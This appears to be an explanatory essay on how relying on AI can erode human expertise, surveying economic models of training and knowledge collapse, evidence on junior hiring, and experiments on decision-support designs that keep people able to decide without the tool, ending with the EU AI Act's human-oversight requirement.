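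*The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a whole organisation. A manager who uses AI in place of junior staff sees the saving in wages. The cost comes when the organisation has to adapt and lacks people who can, and it doesn't appear in any accounts the manager sees. In every version of the model without apprenticeships, the saving the manager sees is more than ten times the measurable part of the cost.

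### Juniors who pay with routine work

Even a patient firm has a reason to neglect skill, because trained people leave. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a firm won't want to pay for training that is useful elsewhere, since a rival can hire the trained person by offering a higher salary and get the benefit of the training.

In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains how professional firms got round this. A law firm could charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. She accepted lower pay in return for learning the profession, and the firm recovered the cost of training her before she was likely to leave. If AI can review the contracts, she has much less to offer the firm in return for training.

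Garicano and Rayo model this formally in *Training in the Age of AI*. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), they assume that an apprentice has too little money to pay for training and can't simply promise to pay later. The expert therefore stretches out the training and profits from her work in the meantime. AI has two opposing effects on this bargain. An apprentice who knows less than the AI no longer produces anything of value, so training her is less profitable. But AI may also make a fully trained person more productive, so there is more to teach and more to gain from teaching it.

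The outcome depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio. This is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

Suppose a trained lawyer produces work worth 300 an hour and a novice who barely outperforms the AI produces 100. The ratio is 3, so the career is safe. If the AI improves until a novice must produce 150 to outperform it, the ratio falls to 2 and the career is no longer guaranteed to be safe. If the better AI also raises the trained lawyer's output to 450, the ratio returns to 3. When the ratio is below the threshold, experts have less knowledge left to sell and training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end the career path.

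The figure of 2.72 depends on how the model represents training, so a law firm with a ratio of 2.6 is not necessarily in trouble. The assumption that novices can't pay for training is only partly true, since many students borrow to go to law school. But people learn some things only at work, and it is hard to get a loan to pay for good mentoring there.

### Whom juniors learn from

Training can get worse even if every junior keeps a job. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models an economy in which everyone starts as a novice and later becomes an expert. A novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert she works for. Experts use machines for some of their routine tasks and hire novices for the rest.

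When machines take over more of these tasks, output rises immediately. The machines do the tasks better, and the best experts need fewer novices, so the others go to weaker experts, who can now start producing. But these novices have worse teachers, and later become worse teachers themselves. With the values Ide uses for illustration, output is at first 68% higher than without the change, but growth per generation falls from about 30% to 10%. After three generations, output is slightly lower than it would have been, and the gap keeps growing.

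Novices would like to pay the best experts to take them on rather than cut training places. But novices have no savings, and they can't borrow because a lender couldn't seize their knowledge if they defaulted, so the most they can offer is to work for free. The experts therefore ignore much of the value of the training places they cut. Whether society loses overall depends on how much weight one gives to future generations.

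Ide's result reverses if automation saves the best experts so much time that they can take on more projects, and so more novices in total. The result also depends on novices learning only from the person they work for. The support agents' software seems to have spread the habits of the stronger agents to the weaker ones, and a tool that did this in law or medicine would make a good mentor less important.

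Other writers make a similar argument without a model. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts get so much out of AI because they spent years developing their judgment, and that AI now lets their successors skip those years. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts that high-level judgment will stay valuable even if routine knowledge work loses its value, but raises the concern that people have always developed this judgment by doing the routine work.

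### What has happened to junior hiring

If these models describe the present, firms that use AI should be hiring fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examined American payroll records up to September 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Employment of experienced workers was stable. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the work rather than help people do it, and it remained when technology companies were left out.

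*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the gap had widened to 19% by August 2026. This means there were 19% fewer young workers in these occupations than there would have been if their employment had kept pace with that in less exposed occupations, not that 19% of them lost their jobs. The study found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

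French data fit this pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with more of the tasks. Fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that said they used AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms. So it seems to have become harder for young people to get hired, while people who already have jobs are staying in them.

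None of this establishes that AI caused the decline. Garicano warned that the graduate hiring figures he cited were only the weakest kind of correlation, and that firms may have been correcting for hiring too many people in 2021. The payroll study is stronger evidence because it compares occupations and controls for what happened at each firm, but something other than AI could still have affected the exposed occupations, especially young workers in them.

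The hiring figures also provide little evidence about skill. Hiring fewer beginners today probably means fewer experts in ten or fifteen years, but those who are hired might learn faster or slower with AI. The figures also don't show whom the beginners work for, which matters most in Ide's model. Ide cites reports that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them, but calls this evidence anecdotal.

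### One system, many users

A hospital deciding whether to maintain its doctors' skills will consider its own patients. It has little reason to consider the hospital across town, although each could be the other's backup. If only one of them loses its software, it can send patients to the other or borrow staff. But if both use the same software, they lose it on the same day and get the same wrong recommendation for the same kind of patient. Skilled doctors are most valuable to everyone when few other hospitals have any, but no hospital is paid for keeping them.

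Caosun and Aral raise, but do not model, the possibility that if many firms let the same skill run down, the economy will lose expertise that no single firm has a reason to protect. Eventually there may be too few experienced people to teach the next generation. The problem might partly correct itself, since scarce skills should pay more, which would give people a reason to learn them. But this correction would take years for skills that take years to learn.

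Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model what happens when a single AI system that pools everyone's knowledge replaces systems that each pool the knowledge of a particular place or topic. In their model, this change always makes people's learning worse in at least one respect. The result concerns people's beliefs rather than their ability to cope with a breakdown, but in both cases a common system removes some useful variety.

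The software's supplier can gain from its customers' loss of skill. In the invented example, the 95% AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, while practised staff would make 100. The AI saves the firm 50,000 a year, which is the most the firm should pay for it. Once the staff are out of practice, they would make 200 errors without it. The same AI is then worth 150,000 a year, so the supplier could charge up to three times as much for it.

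Competition limits what a supplier can charge. If several suppliers offer equally good systems, the firm depends on having some AI but not on any one supplier, so the price should stay well below 150,000. The calculation doesn't show that suppliers try to make their customers less skilled, and they may not need to. Caosun and Aral note that tools that preserve skill and tools that erode it both raise output at first, so sales demonstrations and purchasing departments favour whichever raises it more. They cite an argument by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) that the market supplies too little of the kind of AI that makes workers' expertise more valuable.

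### Knowledge that other people use

When a programmer tracks down a strange bug and posts the solution online, thousands of others can use it. She gets little of that benefit, so she won't consider it when deciding whether to work the problem out herself or ask an AI. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this incentive.

In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as which drugs work against which bacteria, and knowledge of the particular case, such as what is wrong with this patient. People who make an effort to understand their own case also add a little to everyone's general knowledge. An AI that provides good information about the case saves them the effort. Their decisions improve at first, but general knowledge grows more slowly, and some of it goes out of date as the world changes. When people have less general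 knowledge, understanding their own case is less useful, so they make even less effort.

Whether this spiral can end in a complete loss of general knowledge depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The elasticity of effort, ε, is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. When the precision of general knowledge, X, is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X.

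Suppose knowledge, X, falls to a quarter of its previous level. Maintaining it now takes a sixteenth as much effort, and the reward for effort halves. If ε is 2, people make a quarter as much effort as before, which is more than the sixteenth needed, so knowledge recovers. If ε is 6, they make only 1/64 as much, so knowledge keeps falling towards zero. The threshold is an ε of 4, where effort falls to exactly the sixteenth needed.

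When ε is above 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses it all, and a more accurate AI raises the starting level needed to avoid this. If the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge collapses whatever its starting level. When ε is below 4, there is no such threshold, but a more accurate AI still leaves people with less general knowledge in the long run. In both cases, under a further technical condition, improving the AI's accuracy beyond a certain level makes people worse off. This implies that a regulator could help people by making an AI's advice less accurate, which *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* considers politically infeasible.

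Acemoglu and colleagues call the AI's output a recommendation, but in their model it is an estimate of the facts of the case. Their result would therefore apply equally to a descriptive algorithm that gave a doctor a very accurate diagnosis and left the choice of treatment to her.

The possibility of collapse depends on assumptions that critics dispute, including the elasticity, or how strongly effort responds to reward. An elasticity of 4 means that people would cut their effort by about a third if the reward fell by 10%. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* notes that nobody has measured this elasticity. Professional standards could also keep it low. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention that doctors must complete a minimum number of years of training whatever the reward.

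The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This is already false in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check whether a new result is correct. When Acemoglu and colleagues allow AI to produce some general knowledge, the stock of knowledge no longer falls to zero, but a society can still end up with very little, and a more accurate AI still reduces people's effort. The effect would be much less worrying if AI could produce most of the general knowledge people need, but that is harder in fields where it takes years to find out whether an answer was right.

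In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is alike and that the generations don't overlap. Real societies include older people who pass on what they know, and people who enjoy working things out whatever the reward. Robbins argues that adding these older people would change the results about when knowledge is stable. Ide's model has overlapping generations and still produces a slowdown, though there the cause is that novices end up with worse teachers.

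The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing there, and Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the site's decline to people asking AI instead. They also mention that people read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT covers well. These findings support the first step of the model, in which people contribute less once AI can help them. They don't establish that programmers now know less, because many of the missing questions may already have had answers.

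## Ways to keep people able to decide

A hospital that wants its doctors to stay able to choose treatments can change the advice they see from software, have them decide before they see it, or have them work without it. Any of these might help a doctor decide better while using the software, for example by getting her to reject more of its bad recommendations. It might also help her choose well without the software, but most experiments don't test this, and good results with a tool are a poor guide to how well someone does without it. In one experiment with a board game, people with an AI assistant finished with 27 of the 64 discs on average, compared with 22 for people without one. The people who had used the assistant had no reliable advantage when they later played alone, and *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* reports that those who did best with the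 AI tended to do worse without it.

### Changing the advice

The simplest change is to show a doctor information without a recommended action, so that she has to choose. In the crisis-hotline experiment, people followed flags less than recommendations, but nobody tested what they learned. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found that people made better decisions and learned more when they saw an AI's explanation without its recommendation, according to *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024). Someone who sees both can follow the recommendation without reading the explanation.

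In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed going further with what he calls *evaluative AI*. The user picks an option she is considering, and the software shows her the evidence for and against it. The software may rule out unlikely options, but it doesn't have to recommend any option. A doctor who suspects pneumonia would see which of the patient's findings support it and which count against it, and could then do the same for influenza.

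Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a system of this kind for judging whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. It calculates how strongly each feature of the house supports each price, using

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this price) / P(feature | another price)].

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses and 20% of other houses are in a good location. A good location then has a weight of log 3, which is positive, so it counts in favour of a high price. A feature that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero.

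Le and colleagues randomly gave each of 302 people one of three displays and asked them about 12 houses. The system's prediction was wrong for half of the houses.

| What people saw | Agreed with a wrong prediction | Disagreed with a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence about it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for and against every price | 53% | 24% |

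People who saw the evidence for every price also gave the most accurate probabilities and took no longer than the others. Hiding the prediction without showing the other options worked badly, apparently because people ignored the evidence when they couldn't tell which price it was about.

When an AI is wrong half the time, any design that makes people follow it less has an advantage. If the percentages in the table stayed the same with an AI that was right for 90 out of 100 houses, people who saw the evidence for every price would agree with about two fewer wrong predictions than people who saw the prediction, but disagree with about six more correct ones. People would probably trust a better AI more, so the real figures would differ, but the design could easily do more harm than good.

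Kornowicz found no benefit in a similar test. He asked 375 people to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Some could press buttons to see the evidence for and against, while others just saw the AI's estimate. Those with the buttons took about 10 seconds longer per case, and their estimates were less accurate on average, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Only 63% of them looked at the evidence on both sides every time.

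Neither experiment tested people without the tool afterwards. In both, the AI's output is called a recommendation, but it was a predicted price or a probability, which is a description. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if a hospital replaced the instruction "start antibiotics" with evidence for and against each treatment.

Software can also keep the recommendation and explain it better. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose the best exercise for fictional characters. Participants did five cases alone, 14 with an AI that was right about 71% of the time, and five more alone. An ordinary explanation listed the reasons for the recommended exercise. A contrastive one compared that exercise with the one an untrained person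 would probably have chosen (for example, running is better than pilates for losing weight because running is a cardio exercise).

On the last five cases, people who had seen contrastive explanations chose correctly significantly more often than those who had seen ordinary ones (47% vs. 39%). The two groups had done about equally well while they had the AI, so testing only assisted decisions would have missed the benefit.

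People who never had the AI chose correctly only 32% of the time, but this comparison is less reliable because the researchers excluded people with very low scores only from the groups with AI, which made those groups look better. The final test also came immediately after the practice.

### Withholding advice in some cases

A system can vary the help it gives from case to case. Kornowicz describes an experiment by Ma and others (2023) in which people always saw an explanation but saw the recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right. They thought more independently and followed bad advice less often.

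A system could instead choose the cases from which the user would learn most. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes this for machines that share control with a person, such as a car that helps a student learn to race. A student who takes a bend well from the ideal position but struggles to recover after drifting wide would learn most from practising that recovery. In medicine this would create a conflict, because a doctor's weakest cases are also those in which her patients most need the software's help.

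Withholding help has other drawbacks. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that it can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system. The paper also cites evidence that people get round the restrictions when another AI will give them the answer. For example, a doctor whose hospital software won't recommend a treatment can ask a chatbot on her phone.

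### Deciding before seeing the advice

A doctor who works out her own answer before she sees the software's recommendation gets practice at deciding, and her patient still benefits from the software. Psychologists use the term *cognitive forcing function* for a design that makes people think at the moment of decision. Medicine used such designs before AI, for example by having doctors stop to reconsider a diagnosis.

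Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of holding back an AI's suggestions with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. An AI that was right 75% of the time suggested what to replace. Some people had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Others saw it immediately.

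| Choosing the ingredient to replace | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced to think first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The three designs reduced overreliance, but they didn't improve decisions overall because people also rejected more good advice, which offset the gain from rejecting bad advice. In a rough calculation from these averages, when the AI was right, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose correctly about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% for those who had to think first.

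The evidence is mixed for this experiment's well-known finding that people disliked the designs that helped them most. Participants rated the forced designs as more complex, but on average they were not significantly less willing to use them. There is stronger evidence that people who liked and trusted the AI less did better when it was wrong. That may be because effort is unpleasant, or because people who noticed the AI's mistakes had good reason to trust it less.

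Forcing also helped some people more than others, with the greatest benefit for those who enjoy difficult thinking. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a 2025 experiment by de Jong and others. Participants engaged with the forced step when they felt able to reason through the problem, and otherwise relied on the AI. Beginners may therefore benefit least from it.

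Predicting before seeing an algorithm's risk score did improve people's final predictions in a larger experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019). Green and Chen asked 1,156 people to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. They tested five ways of presenting the score, and in both settings people did best when they made their own prediction, saw the score and then predicted again.

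Experienced professionals may respond differently. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who gave their own opinion first made less use of an AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. They may have been reluctant to give up an answer once they had committed to it.

None of these results shows whether people stay able to decide alone. The best evidence on this question is still the 12-week chess experiment, in which players improved more when they had to choose a move before seeing the best one. The exercise experiment also had a group that chose first and then saw an explanation comparing their choice with the AI's. They chose correctly in 43% of the final cases, not significantly more than the 39% for people who immediately saw the recommendation with an ordinary explanation. The group that chose first also felt less competent and less free to make their own choices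 than people who saw a contrastive explanation before choosing.

Much of the drawback is lost time. If a doctor makes 60 decisions a day, a 30-second wait for each adds half an hour. De Jong doubts workplaces that reward speed would accept such delays, especially when a competing product offers the same advice without them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much interruption can make people perform worse.

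The effect may also wear off. De Jong compares repeated prompts to computer warnings, which people learn to dismiss without reading. A doctor who must enter an answer before the software shows its own could type "antibiotics" every time. Even if she takes the prompt seriously, she may reflect only when the software tells her to, which would leave her no better prepared to work without it.

### Chatbots that ask questions

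Designers can also change how a chatbot talks. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study presented at the CHI conference in 2026, followed 67 people for a month. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

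The conversations raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items discussed. But on the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because people missed more fakes. Accuracy at the start of each session, before the chatbot conversation, fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance.

The difference between these two declines suggests a temporary effect, such as tiredness or waiting for help that no longer came, more than a lasting loss of skill. The study also had no group without the chatbot, so it can't establish that AI caused either decline.

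The researchers also found that when the chatbot asked more guiding questions, people tended to be better at spotting fakes alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), although they did slightly worse during the conversation. Danry says in MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at helping people learn.

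That is plausible, but the study provides only weak evidence for it. Everyone used the same chatbot, and the researchers classified its conversations afterwards instead of assigning people to different styles. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with how well people did before talking to the chatbot. Questions from earlier sessions may have taught people something, or the chatbot may have asked more questions of those who were already good at the task. The researchers also tested many styles, so a few correlations would probably look significant by chance.

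People whom the chatbot asked about their confidence tended to do worse when they later worked alone (−0.42), so not every kind of question was associated with better results. The study of the guided tutor in Turkey is stronger evidence that a chatbot can avoid harming students by giving hints instead of answers, because the researchers randomly assigned classes to use the tutor.

### Showing people what they hand over

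Maier and colleagues left the chatbot unrestricted and tried to change what people asked of it. In August 2026, they had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems with the chatbot and then solve six without it. The chatbot gave only guidance unless asked for more. After each practice problem, some participants read a short note about how they had used the chatbot, what this meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding. Others earned 1 point instead of 10 for a correct answer if they had asked for the complete solution.

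| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Problems solved alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 65% |
| Chatbot only | 18% | 62% |
| Chatbot and notes | 13% | 67% |
| Chatbot and fewer points for asking | 15% | 58% |
| Chatbot, notes and fewer points | 10% | 64% |

The notes significantly reduced requests for full answers and improved later scores. There was no evidence that the points did either, but the points weren't worth money, so a real reward might still work.

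The two groups that received notes scored about 66% on average, compared with 60% for the two chatbot groups that didn't and 65% for people who had no chatbot. The notes therefore seem to have prevented a loss without helping people learn more with the chatbot than they would from ordinary practice.

It isn't clear how the notes worked. People who received them asked for the full answer on slightly fewer problems, about half a problem fewer on average, which seems too little extra practice to explain the whole improvement. Being reminded to check their own understanding may have helped directly. The notes are easy to provide and take nothing away from the user, so they are worth trying in a workplace, where they would have to keep working for years instead of minutes. A hospital could tell a doctor, for example, how often she had accepted a recommendation without opening the patient's chart.

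### Working without the tool

The most direct remedy is to have people do some of the work themselves. This takes time and, if the software is better than they are, leads to more wrong decisions. It's also not obvious how much practice is enough.

In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived, though the AI-free days were part of a trial and not meant as training. If the AI caused the decline in their detection rate, regular work without it was not enough to prevent that decline. This may be because a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, so she gets practice at looking but little chance to learn from her mistakes.

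Aviation has dealt with the same problem for longer. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand in suitable conditions, because it was concerned that constant use of automation could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft from trouble. But the 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble with the thinking involved in flying than with controlling the aircraft by hand. A pilot who steers by hand while the computer chooses the route is practising the skill that seems to last best. Similarly, a doctor who types in an order chosen by software gets no practice at choosing treatments.

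Simulated cases avoid some of these problems. No patient gets a worse treatment while a doctor practises, and the case's designer can tell her straight away whether she chose well. She can rarely learn this so quickly from real patients' outcomes. A hospital can also include rare cases, or ones in which the software's recommendation is wrong. But practising takes time away from patients, and the doctor may be more alert in a simulation than on a busy ward.

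A hospital can also use simulations to test how well people decide without the tool, and it needs such tests to know whether any remedy is working. Results with the tool switched on can overstate how well people would do alone, as they did in the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*.

A hospital would learn most by testing its doctors before it installs the software and again every year, using new cases of similar difficulty. If it also gave the software to some departments later than others, it could compare doctors who had used the software with those who hadn't yet. Doctors may reasonably fear that a bad result will be used against them, so the hospital may have to promise to use the tests only for training.

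### A legal duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The EU has postponed these requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

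A doctor may know about automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much, but to correct for it she still has to work out whether a particular recommendation is wrong. Green and Chen's participants were poor at judging how accurate the algorithm was, and how accurate they were themselves, however the risk scores were presented. They also didn't rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. They were members of the public, so judges and loan officers might do better, but the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied mostly did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it.

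Green later criticised laws that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people generally can't do what these laws expect of them, so the laws make flawed algorithms seem safer than they are. He wanted to require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that any human oversight they rely on is effective.

Some people do oversee algorithms well. A tenth of those judges beat the algorithm, and the physicians in the sepsis experiment did much better than they would have by always following their algorithm's advice. A person who can override a decision also gives those affected someone to appeal to, even if she doesn't make decisions more accurate on average. But neither point answers Green's demand for evidence, because an agency can't assume that its own staff are among the capable ones, and an appeal does little good if the person who hears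 it can no longer judge the case.

A duty to oversee could even hasten the loss of skill if overseers spend all day reading and approving recommendations, since that may give them little practice at choosing. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but not to test how well those people decide without the system. An organisation could therefore appoint a competent overseer and not notice if she gradually lost that competence.
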